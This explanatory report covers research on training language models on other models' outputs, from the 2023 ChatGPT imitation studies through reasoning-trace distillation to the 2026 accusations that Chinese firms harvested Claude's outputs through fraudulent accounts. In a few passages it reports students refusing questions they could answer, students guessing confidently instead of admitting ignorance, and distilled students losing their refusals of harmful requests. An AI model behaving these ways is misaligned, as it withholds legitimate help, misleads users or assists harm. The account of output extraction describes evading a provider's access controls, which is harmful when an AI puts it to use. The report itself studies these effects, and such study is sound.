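The Natural Questions column gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one, and the summaries column measures word overlap with a reference summary. On Natural Questions, targeted imitation closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between the larger student and ChatGPT, while broad imitation lowered the student's score by 5 points. On summaries, both kinds of imitation helped, and for the smaller student broad imitation worked almost as well as targeted imitation. Summarising depends more on following the instruction than on stored knowledge, because the facts are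 in the text being summarised.

### What the students copied

Gudibande and colleagues' measurements of style help explain the crowd workers' ratings. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time before imitation training, 50% after 20 million tokens of imitation data and 81% after 150 million. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt used a list 83% of the time, so almost no gap remained. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 99% within the first 20 million tokens, and answer lengths came to track ChatGPT's closely.

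ChatGPT and the student model both answered a prompt about how actor-critic algorithms, a family of reinforcement learning methods, improve on an older method. Each wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right. The student's list was wrong throughout, but only someone who knew the subject would notice. Crowd workers who lacked that knowledge, or the time to check, tended to choose answers that sounded confident. Using GPT-4 as the judge did not solve the problem, because its ratings followed the same trends, with only a somewhat stronger preference for ChatGPT.

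The student models copied some useful behaviour from ChatGPT. They learned to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT does, and they produced less toxic text than the base model on a standard test. A developer with a good base model can therefore get this behaviour without paying people to write examples of it.

### Fine-tuning as a way of drawing out knowledge

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to draw on that knowledge. The targeted result fits this conclusion well. Six thousand questions cover a tiny part of Wikipedia, so the larger student probably gained its 7 points by learning to answer this type of question with knowledge LLaMA already had from pretraining, rather than by memorising answers.

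The student may also have learned the benchmark's format. The training questions imitated the benchmark's, with answers of only a few words, and the scoring required an exact match. A student used to writing long, conversational answers could lose points without losing any factual knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict between the conversational training data and the benchmarks. The drop from 20 to 15 is therefore weak evidence that broad imitation damaged the student's factual knowledge, although the lack of any gain on several different benchmarks is harder to dismiss.

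"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" recommended building better base models, because using a larger student improved scores far more than adding imitation data did. It argued that imitation was a small threat to companies with a large lead in pretraining, but that a company that had only fine-tuned a public model on private data was easier to copy. The 2023 abstract called imitation "a false promise". The 2024 version kept the title but acknowledged that imitation can help teach a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs.

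### The argument that imitation teaches guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that if fine-tuning draws out existing knowledge, copying a teacher model that contains more knowledge than the student might do harm. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he described a language model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning what to do with that graph. Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo". A model that already contains this fact learns to output it, but one that lacks it learns to produce a name anyway. Whoever writes the data can't easily avoid the second case, because they don't know which facts the model contains. Schulman predicted that student models like Alpaca would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more.

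Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, had made the same point about models that imitate people, and it can be put in terms of probabilities. Let x be a question and u a fact that the teacher knows and the student does not. The teacher's answer a depends on both. The student has to manage without u, so the best it can do is average over the possibilities:

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_u P(u\mid x)\,q(a\mid x,u).$$

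q is the teacher's distribution over answers, and P(u | x) is the probability of each possible fact given only the information available to the student. Sampling from this average is the same as picking a possible fact at random and then answering as though it were certain. For example, a student may narrow a film's release down to four equally likely years. The distillation loss is lowest when the student gives each year a probability of 0.25, so it names one of them in the teacher's confident tone and is wrong three times out of four. The data doesn't train it to write "I don't know" here, because the teacher knew the year.

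Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, applied the argument to the open models that imitated ChatGPT that spring. He added that a student may also learn the opposite mistake, refusing questions it could have answered because the teacher could not answer them. He expected imitation to work for tasks like summarising a supplied text, which agrees with the summary scores above. For factual questions he recommended reinforcement learning, in which the student writes its own answers and gets low scores for invented ones.

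Readers objected in the comments under Goldberg's essay. One pointed out that fine-tuning usually adjusts all of a model's weights, so it might teach the missing fact, as pretraining does. Another asked for evidence, citing OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, where models fine-tuned on human demonstrations hallucinated less than the base models.

### A controlled test

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues provided evidence a year later in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts. They labelled a question Unknown if none of the answers was right, and 36% of questions fell into this category. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained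 different shares of Unknown questions, all paired with correct answers, and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-back questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the Unknown examples and they did little harm. With training continued to 50 passes, it learned them all and its accuracy on other questions fell. Over all the runs, test accuracy in percent roughly followed

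$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,K-8.3\,U,$$

where K and U are the fractions of the dataset made up of Known and Unknown examples that the model had learned so far. The damage was worst when every training example was Unknown. On test questions that the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning, accuracy went from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know" in a dataset where half the questions were Unknown. With early stopping, the model trained on this version answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The model trained on the original dataset answered every question and got 43.0% right. Across all test questions, the "I don't know" training reduced correct answers from 43% to about 36% and wrong answers from 57% to about 22%.

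These results support part of Schulman's argument, but the experiment used correct answers from a database rather than from a teacher model, and it covered only one student and very short answers. Schulman was also mainly concerned with questions the student can't answer, while the main effect here was that the model got questions wrong that it used to get right. Gekhman and colleagues cite two results closer to Schulman's case. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions much as their training data responded to unfamiliar examples. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that a student became less factual when trained on text from a model that could look things up than on text from one that could not.

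Guessing is also a doubtful explanation for the lower Natural Questions scores in 2023, because Gudibande and colleagues trained on their data only once, and in this experiment the harm appeared only after many passes. However, the two studies used different models and settings, so guessing remains possible.

### Guessing or interference

More recent work has reproduced the effect but questions the explanation for it. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in newer Qwen and Llama models, accuracy on facts a model had known fell by about 15 points as it learned new ones. Accuracy stayed level when the training data contained only known facts.

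They then taught a model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model could not have known where either kind of place was, so if learning to guess caused the harm, both kinds should have been about equally harmful. With a million invented facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes lowered it by at most 4. Names with one or two pieces replaced by code fell in between.

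Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the new facts interfere with similar old ones. In their simplified model, one training step on a new place j with answer a changes the score of a country y for an old place h by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,\,k_h\rangle.$$

Here η is the learning rate, the vectors u represent countries in the model's output layer, ū is their average weighted by the model's current prediction, and the vectors k represent places inside the model. The last factor is the overlap between the vectors for the two places. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar internal representations. A random code overlaps much less with Milan, so teaching the model that the code is in Greece does little damage.

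The damage increased steadily as the place names became more realistic. That is harder to explain if the model had learned to guess only about places with strange names, as a defender of the guessing argument could argue. The experiment again measured the loss of known facts, so it doesn't show how often a student invents answers to questions it could never answer.

Their remedy is to distill the student from an earlier copy of itself. They save the copy early in fine-tuning, then penalize the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and those of the model in training. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, with almost no effect on learning the new ones. They also tried it on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, which are the outputs of a real teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the factual accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by 7.4 points from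 its peak, and the penalty reduced the drop to 1.7. The two students were rated about the same for following instructions, at 50.5% and 52.3%.

### How well the 2023 conclusions held up

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), a paper by Vicuna's developers, soon cast doubt on the finding that broad imitation adds no knowledge. It reported that training on 370 million tokens of ShareGPT conversations, more than twice the largest amount Gudibande and colleagues used, raised MMLU scores from 47.0 to 52.1 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and from 35.2 to 47.1 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The two groups also prepared their data and trained their models differently, so the amount of data may not fully explain the disagreement.

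The same experiments support the warning about style. Training on only 3,000 selected conversations raised the smaller model's MMLU score by 2 points but more than doubled the score GPT-4 gave its conversation, from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. Training on the full dataset added almost 10 more points on MMLU and hardly changed GPT-4's score. Vicuna also remained well behind GPT-3.5, its teacher's model family, on tasks where answers are easy to check. On mathematics, Vicuna won 18.0% of its comparisons with other models, while GPT-3.5 won 63.8%. The gap was smaller on writing, where Vicuna won 39.7% and GPT-3.5 won 50.9%.

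The view that fine-tuning draws out existing knowledge has held up better, with some refinement. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta took this research into account when it fine-tuned Llama 3, and kept the examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining. They also found that the choice of facts matters. In their experiments, training only on questions the model always got right gave 40.5% accuracy, while training on questions it sometimes got right gave 43.6%. Fine-tuning can evidently teach a student to make better use of facts it only partly knows, as well as change its style.

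The broader claim that imitation can't close much of the gap in ability no longer holds now that models can be trained on reasoning traces, which the 2023 datasets did not include. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter student trained on a stronger model's traces solved problems its base model could not, though *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found this kind of gain only where the teacher supplied new knowledge.

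Gudibande and colleagues had not ruled out results like these. They had tested one teacher and students of at most 13 billion parameters, using simple methods to collect data, and they noted that a trainer could also use the teacher to score a student's own answers.

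## Small models trained on written-out reasoning

A reasoning trace is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that student models trained on long traces could do far better than the 2023 imitators of ChatGPT, at least on problems whose answers a program can check.

### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek first trained a 671-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, without showing it worked solutions. The model wrote many attempts at each problem, and training made the attempts with correct answers more likely. Its written reasoning grew longer during training and began to include checks and changes of approach. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a set of 30 contest problems for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model that DeepSeek released as R1 went through further rounds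 of training and scored 79.8%.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes a much simpler procedure for training smaller models. The researchers gave a partly trained version of R1 a large collection of problems, sampled several attempts at each and kept only the correct ones. They checked some answers with fixed rules and had another DeepSeek model compare others with a reference answer. They also threw out attempts that mixed languages or were hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples, nearly all in mathematics and programming. They added about 200,000 other samples, such as writing, translation and factual questions, then fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on the whole set without reinforcement learning.

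| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | R1 samples | 28.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | R1 samples | 55.5 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | R1 samples | 50.4 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | R1 samples | 69.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | R1 samples | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B | Reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 40.2 |
| Llama 70B | R1 samples | 70.0 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's own | 9.3 | 32.9 |
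| R1 (the teacher) | DeepSeek's own | 79.8 | 65.9 |

The scores are percentages of problems solved in a single attempt. The most useful comparison is between the two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. DeepSeek trained one by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, and it reached 47.0% on AIME. The other, trained on R1's samples, reached 72.6%, or about eight more problems out of 30.

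The comparison leaves out the resources used to train R1, which the student's training depended on. It also doesn't establish a limit for reinforcement learning at this size. QwQ-32B, a later Qwen model of the same size trained partly by reinforcement learning, scored 78.3% on the same contest in tests reported in *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025).

Smaller models have more trouble learning from reinforcement learning alone, because it can only reinforce correct attempts that the model already sometimes produces. DeepSeek's early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters gave no meaningful improvement on AIME. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, found the same with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks that involve operating a computer. Reinforcement learning alone raised its average score on three benchmarks from 2.7% to 3.6%.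 Fine-tuning on another model's traces raised it to 15.1%, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to 21.7%.

### Trace-trained models since R1

Guha and colleagues used QwQ-32B as the teacher to generate 1.2 million samples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Their student, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 69.0% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025. On the same tests, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 51.3% and 38.0%. The best large models were already well ahead, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92.3% and 76.3%.

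By 2026 researchers were using the same method for longer practical tasks. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 100,000 records of another model working at a computer terminal. The share of tasks it solved rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real faults in published software, and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of harder command-line tasks. It was the best model of its size or smaller among those that were from the Qwen3 generation or earlier and trained on public data.

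Distilling long reasoning traces is now the main way to give small models reasoning skills, according to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026). In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert describes traces as only an early step for the leading open models, used to start a model off in a new domain before a long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning. He argues that distillation contributes a shrinking share of these models' final performance.

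The students became better at reasoning but less safe. Guha and colleagues gave them 400 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the replies. The Qwen model they started from got the worst possible rating on 14.5% of the requests, and OpenThinker3-7B on 55.5%. The fine-tuning dataset contained no safety examples, so fine-tuning probably weakened the original model's trained tendency to refuse. The distilled students were also fragile in a way that contest scores don't reveal. Changing the details of a simple word problem, but not its structure, could take OpenThinker-32B, a larger student in the series, from almost always right to almost always wrong.

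### What a trace adds to an answer

Suppose the question is 17 × 24. A student trained on the bare answer gets one target, 408, and must learn to produce it in a single step. With the trace "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408", it gets a target at every token, and each one is easy to predict from the text before it. For a question x, a trace of tokens r₁ to r_T and an answer a, the loss is

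$$-\log p(r,a\mid x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(r_t\mid x,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})-\log p(a\mid x,r).$$

If a small model is trained only on the answer a to a problem x, the loss is just −log p(a | x), and the training example leaves out the calculation. Written-out steps include the calculation, and they are reusable, since a step such as 17 × 4 comes up in many other problems.

Traces reduce the problem that Schulman and Gao described, in which the teacher answers from information the student lacks. If the teacher writes down the intermediate result its answer depends on, the student can learn to derive the answer from that result instead of guessing. Traces help less when the missing information is a fact, because the student still has to produce that fact when it writes its own trace.

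Long traces also provide far more text. DeepSeek's samples averaged 5,355 tokens, so the set totaled about 4.3 billion, almost 30 times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used. Guha and colleagues tested how much length matters by training on 12,000 traces and then on shortened versions of them. They removed the passages in which the teacher reconsiders its work, which cut the average trace from 11,593 tokens to 328. The student's average over four benchmarks fell from 51.4% to 26.3%, and its AIME score fell from 34% to 5%. The cuts removed so much text that the test can't separate the value of self-correction from the value of detailed working. When they instead kept only whole traces of up to 8,192 tokens, the average fell less, to 42.3%, though this also left fewer examples.

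Another advantage is that a trainer can check the final answer and discard the trace if the answer is wrong. This requires a reference answer or a set of program tests, but nobody has to write or grade the reasoning. The check is imperfect because a trace with a mistake can still end in the right answer.

Discarding wrong traces did not help in Guha and colleagues' experiments. They generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and tried several ways of choosing which half to keep. Students trained on a random half averaged 41.6% over eight benchmarks, while students trained on answers that a GPT model had judged correct averaged 40.0%. A wrong trace may still contain many good steps, and filtering tends to remove the hardest questions, which may be the most useful.

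Filtering may matter more where the teacher is often wrong. In a smaller experiment, Guha and colleagues had R1 classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, which it did with 73.9% accuracy. They sampled five traces for each of 2,000 opinions and kept those that agreed with the majority. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on these traces reached 81.9%. They did not train a student on unfiltered traces for comparison, so filtering may not account for all of the improvement.

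### Stronger models that teach less well

Guha and colleagues compared R1 as a teacher with QwQ-32B, which has about a twentieth as many parameters. They had both models answer the same questions, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 answers from each teacher.

| Training questions | Teacher | Code | Mathematics | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | QwQ-32B | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 | 44.2 |
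| Code | R1 | 27.2 | 54.7 | 46.5 | 42.3 |
| Mathematics | QwQ-32B | 10.9 | 71.6 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
| Mathematics | R1 | 14.9 | 64.8 | 46.7 | 41.6 |

QwQ-32B was the better teacher on average, although R1 scored slightly higher across twelve benchmarks, at 65.3% against 64.2%. QwQ-32B was a little better at AIME, so its advantage in teaching mathematics is not very surprising. The science scores are more surprising. R1 scored 73.7% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and QwQ-32B scored 65.0%, yet QwQ-32B's students did 6.5 points better in science when the training questions were about mathematics. R1's students did slightly better when the questions were about code.

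Raoof and colleagues found a clearer case when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 records of computer work from each of five teachers. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest teacher on these benchmarks, but its student scored lowest, averaging 11.9%. The student of GLM 4.7, an older and weaker Chinese model, averaged 18.2%. The difference may be partly because OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning, while GLM 4.7 has public weights, so anyone can record its full reasoning. Lambert points out that data without the reasoning tokens are very hard to train on.

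*When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) compared 30 teachers and six students on six tasks, and found that even when several teachers answer a question correctly, the strongest one's answer is not necessarily the best to train on. It consistently improved results by choosing among the correct answers according to how hard each would be for the particular student to learn.

Always choosing a smaller teacher doesn't work either. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often did worse than QwQ-32B, but a 4-billion-parameter teacher could also be ineffective for a 14-billion-parameter student. Neither size nor model family was a reliable guide to pairing teachers with students.

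### Predicting the best teacher from the student's gradients

Testing every candidate teacher means generating a full dataset from each and training a student on it. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes GRACE, a score that takes less compute and is calculated before any training.

The score uses the student's gradient for each of the teacher's answers, meaning the direction and size of the change that training on that answer would make to the student's weights. Panigrahi and colleagues collect four answers from the teacher to each of 512 questions, compute the student's gradient for each answer, compress it to 512 numbers and adjust for the answer's length. They split the questions into ten parts. Nine parts show which directions of change are common and which are rare, and the tenth tests how large the changes are along each direction. For one such split, the score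 is

$$\sum_{j}\frac{1}{\lambda_j+\nu/d}\;\overline{(h\cdot u_j)^2}.$$

Here h is the gradient for an answer in the tenth part, and the bar is an average over those answers. The u_j are the directions found in the other nine parts, λ_j is the share of those parts' gradients that lies along direction j, d is 512, and ν is a constant that keeps the fraction from getting too large. The procedure repeats until each part has served once as the tenth, and the final score is the average of the results, where lower is better.

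If we ignore ν, a change along a direction with a share of 0.5 is multiplied by 2, and an equal change along a direction with a share of 0.01 is multiplied by 100. A teacher therefore scores poorly if its answers would require large changes, especially changes that few of its other answers support, because those are more likely to reflect one example than a general skill.

Both parts of the score are necessary. A measure based only on the variety of gradient directions rated the untrained student, acting as its own teacher, highest because its nearly random answers were very varied, but training on those answers gave an accuracy of 4%. A measure based only on gradient size did not account for the benefit of variety and could not identify a good temperature for sampling the teacher's answers.

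Panigrahi and colleagues tested 15 teachers, each at several temperatures, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The student's final accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with GRACE, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering, and only 0.11 with the teacher's own accuracy. The most accurate teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, produced a student with 44.5% accuracy, 7.7 points below the best student. The teacher chosen using GRACE produced a student within 0.3 points of the best. On MATH, a set of harder contest problems, choosing the teacher by GRACE instead of by accuracy improved a 3-billion-parameter student by only 2 points.

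GRACE needs the student's weights but only text from the teacher, so it works with black-box access to the teacher. The experiments used small students and teachers that write short reasoning, so it is unclear how well the score works for traces as long as R1's. The score can also be misleading, because a teacher that repeats itself writes very predictable text, which gives small gradients and a good score even if the student learns little from it.

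### Weak teachers during pretraining

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) studied teacher choice in pretraining, where they could control each teacher's strength. They trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four model sizes (0.7 to 8 billion parameters) and six amounts of training text (10 to 300 billion tokens). Each teacher then helped train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens.

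This was not training on a teacher's text. The student read ordinary web pages and learned both to predict the actual next token and to match the teacher's full list of probabilities for it. The loss was

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{text}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{teacher}},$$

where the first part is the usual cross-entropy on the real text, the second is the KL divergence from the teacher, and α sets how much the teacher counts. Lu and Liu tried six values of α for each teacher.

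A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, smaller than the student and trained on fewer tokens (30 billion), still improved the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 1.3% relative to ordinary pretraining. A teacher with the same design and amount of training as the student improved it by 1.5%. The weaker teacher worked best with a low α. The real text can correct a weak teacher's errors, but a student trained only on that teacher's writing wouldn't get this correction.

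Making the teacher stronger helped the student only up to a point. The 8-billion-parameter teacher improved the student's accuracy by 4.3% when the teacher had been trained on 30 billion tokens, but by only 2.8% after 300 billion, although the teacher had become more accurate. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter one improved the student most, also by 4.3%.

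These effects are small. A 4.3% improvement on a baseline of 40.1% is less than two percentage points, and Lu and Liu report the best of six values of α for each type of test, which favours lucky runs. The decline was also uneven, with gains of 3.2% at 50 billion tokens and 3.9% at 80 billion. But the student's ability to predict text unlike its training data, which is a smoother measure, also peaked and then fell for the two largest teachers.

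### Why a stronger teacher can be worse

One explanation is that a small student can't reproduce the reasoning of a much more capable teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that students of up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long traces or from larger teachers. These students did better when trained on a mixture of long and short traces, or of traces from larger and smaller teachers.

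Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran these experiments and added the students' scores from before distillation. In most cases distillation had made the students worse at mathematics, so the original study largely compared how much worse they became with each teacher. It had also kept only problems that both teachers solved, which removed the stronger teacher's advantage on hard ones.

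Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose reasoning puzzles on which students had more to learn, and used all of each teacher's correct traces. When the teachers differed in size, signs of a capacity gap appeared on eight of the eleven tasks where distillation helped, but when they differed in trace length, signs appeared on only two of ten. Where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well or better, mainly because it supplied more correct examples. The capacity gap therefore seems real but modest, and a large difference in teacher accuracy can outweigh it. It also can't easily explain why GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than GLM 4.7, since both are far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter student.

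A student may also struggle to follow a trace that skips steps or is written in an unfamiliar style, and an unfamiliar style can weaken reasoning skills the student already has. In Panigrahi and colleagues' experiments, the Gemma teachers were accurate but extremely concise, and their students did poorly. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* reports that teachers from distant model families often produced worse results. But family is only a rough guide, since Panigrahi and colleagues' Llama student learned more from a Qwen teacher than from any Llama teacher.

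*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) argues that selecting the reasoning steps a student finds most predictable discards the most valuable ones, such as an unexpected way of breaking up a problem. Its method has each teacher restate the problem in its own words and measures how predictable the student finds the restatement. This tests whether the student can follow the teacher's language without penalising the teacher for new ideas. On-policy distillation largely avoids unfamiliar text, but the trainer still has to choose a teacher.

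Variety is the third candidate. A teacher that solves every problem in the same way gives the student less to generalise from, but sampling at a very high temperature produces varied but nonsensical solutions. In Panigrahi and colleagues' tests, student accuracy rose and then fell as the teacher's temperature increased, and was highest at 0.8 for one Qwen teacher and 0.4 for a smaller one.

More varied questions sometimes gave worse results. Guha and colleagues got an average of 41.3% with code questions from the two best sources and 36.4% with questions from sixteen, because the extra sources were worse. Sampling 16 answers to each question let them enlarge the dataset without finding new questions. But when Raoof and colleagues used records of computer work, adding more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping somewhere between 31,600 and 100,000 examples. Scores kept rising when they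 rewrote one source's 997 task descriptions into more than 21,000 versions.

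## The dispute over training on Claude's outputs

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, does not sell access to it in China, and its terms bar anyone from training a competing model on Claude's answers without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models.

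### The accusations and the replies

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a list of criteria, answering political questions in ways that censors would accept |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, using and coordinating tools |

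Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic did not publish the exchanges or measure how much the companies' models had improved. It still wrote that these companies' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", and used this claim to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which it already supported.

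The US government made a similar accusation in April, in a memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Kratsios conceded that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they could seem comparable on some benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that such models no longer always fall short of the original, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model.

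In July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, answered that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15. Wallstreetcn, in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, quoted Xia's joke that training a new leading model in 15 days must be a Guinness record. Xia's dates don't rule out a late addition of Fable's outputs, because 15 days is too short to build such a model but fine-tuning takes much less time. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that other researchers said evidence for the accusation was lacking.

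In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said distillation was widespread in both China and the United States.

The most detailed accusation came in September, in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026) from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. They wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also called DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

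The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement", based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But the scale of a campaign shows how much a company wanted the data and doesn't measure how much its models improved as a result. Some of the details are also hard to reconcile with the dates. The agencies' list of teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 includes GPT-5, which came out about seven months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions. They also repeated the claim that Moonshot had trained K3 on significant amounts of Fable 5 data, but Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, thinks Fable 5 came too late to have affected K3.

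Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", as ABC News reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesman called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that the ministry had not addressed any allegation about a particular company.

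In November, Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The report, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), gives several examples of researchers openly describing training on US models' outputs. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them. The team used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba researchers had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. These cases confirm that the practice exists, but they are much smaller than the campaigns Anthropic described.

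Reuters also reported on talks in Chengdu in July, where Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

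### How much information the text carries

Anthropic counted exchanges, but an exchange can be a sentence or a long programming session. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay published in his newsletter Interconnects soon after the announcement, Lambert estimated how much text the exchanges contained. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he calculated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That is roughly 35 to 90 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train its small models on R1's samples. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model after pretraining.

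He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to noticeably affect its next large model. On the same assumption, they contain about 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, which could matter a great deal to a smaller student model, such as the one Raoof and colleagues trained on 100,000 records of computer work. However, each of those records covered a whole task, while an exchange may be only one step of a task, and DeepSeek used some of its exchanges for grading.

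The students in DeepSeek's own experiments learned a great deal from R1's text, though some critics doubt that text alone can transfer much of a model's ability. Epoch AI says in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that those students had access to R1's probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on written samples. Lambert pointed out that the services companies sell don't expose the probabilities needed for distillation as Hinton and colleagues defined it, but a large sample of text gives an estimate of the same distillation loss.

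Training on reasoning traces from commercial models can also improve a small student model's math scores. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on traces from small or mid-sized models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The student solved 0.76% of the GSM8K problems before training and 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone. With traces, it solved between 51.75% and 54.78%, depending on the teacher. Part of this gain may not be new mathematical skill, because the starting score is so low that the untrained student may often have failed to give an answer in the required form. On MATH, the student scored between 12.09% and 16.33% with traces, compared with 11.25% with questions and answers alone.

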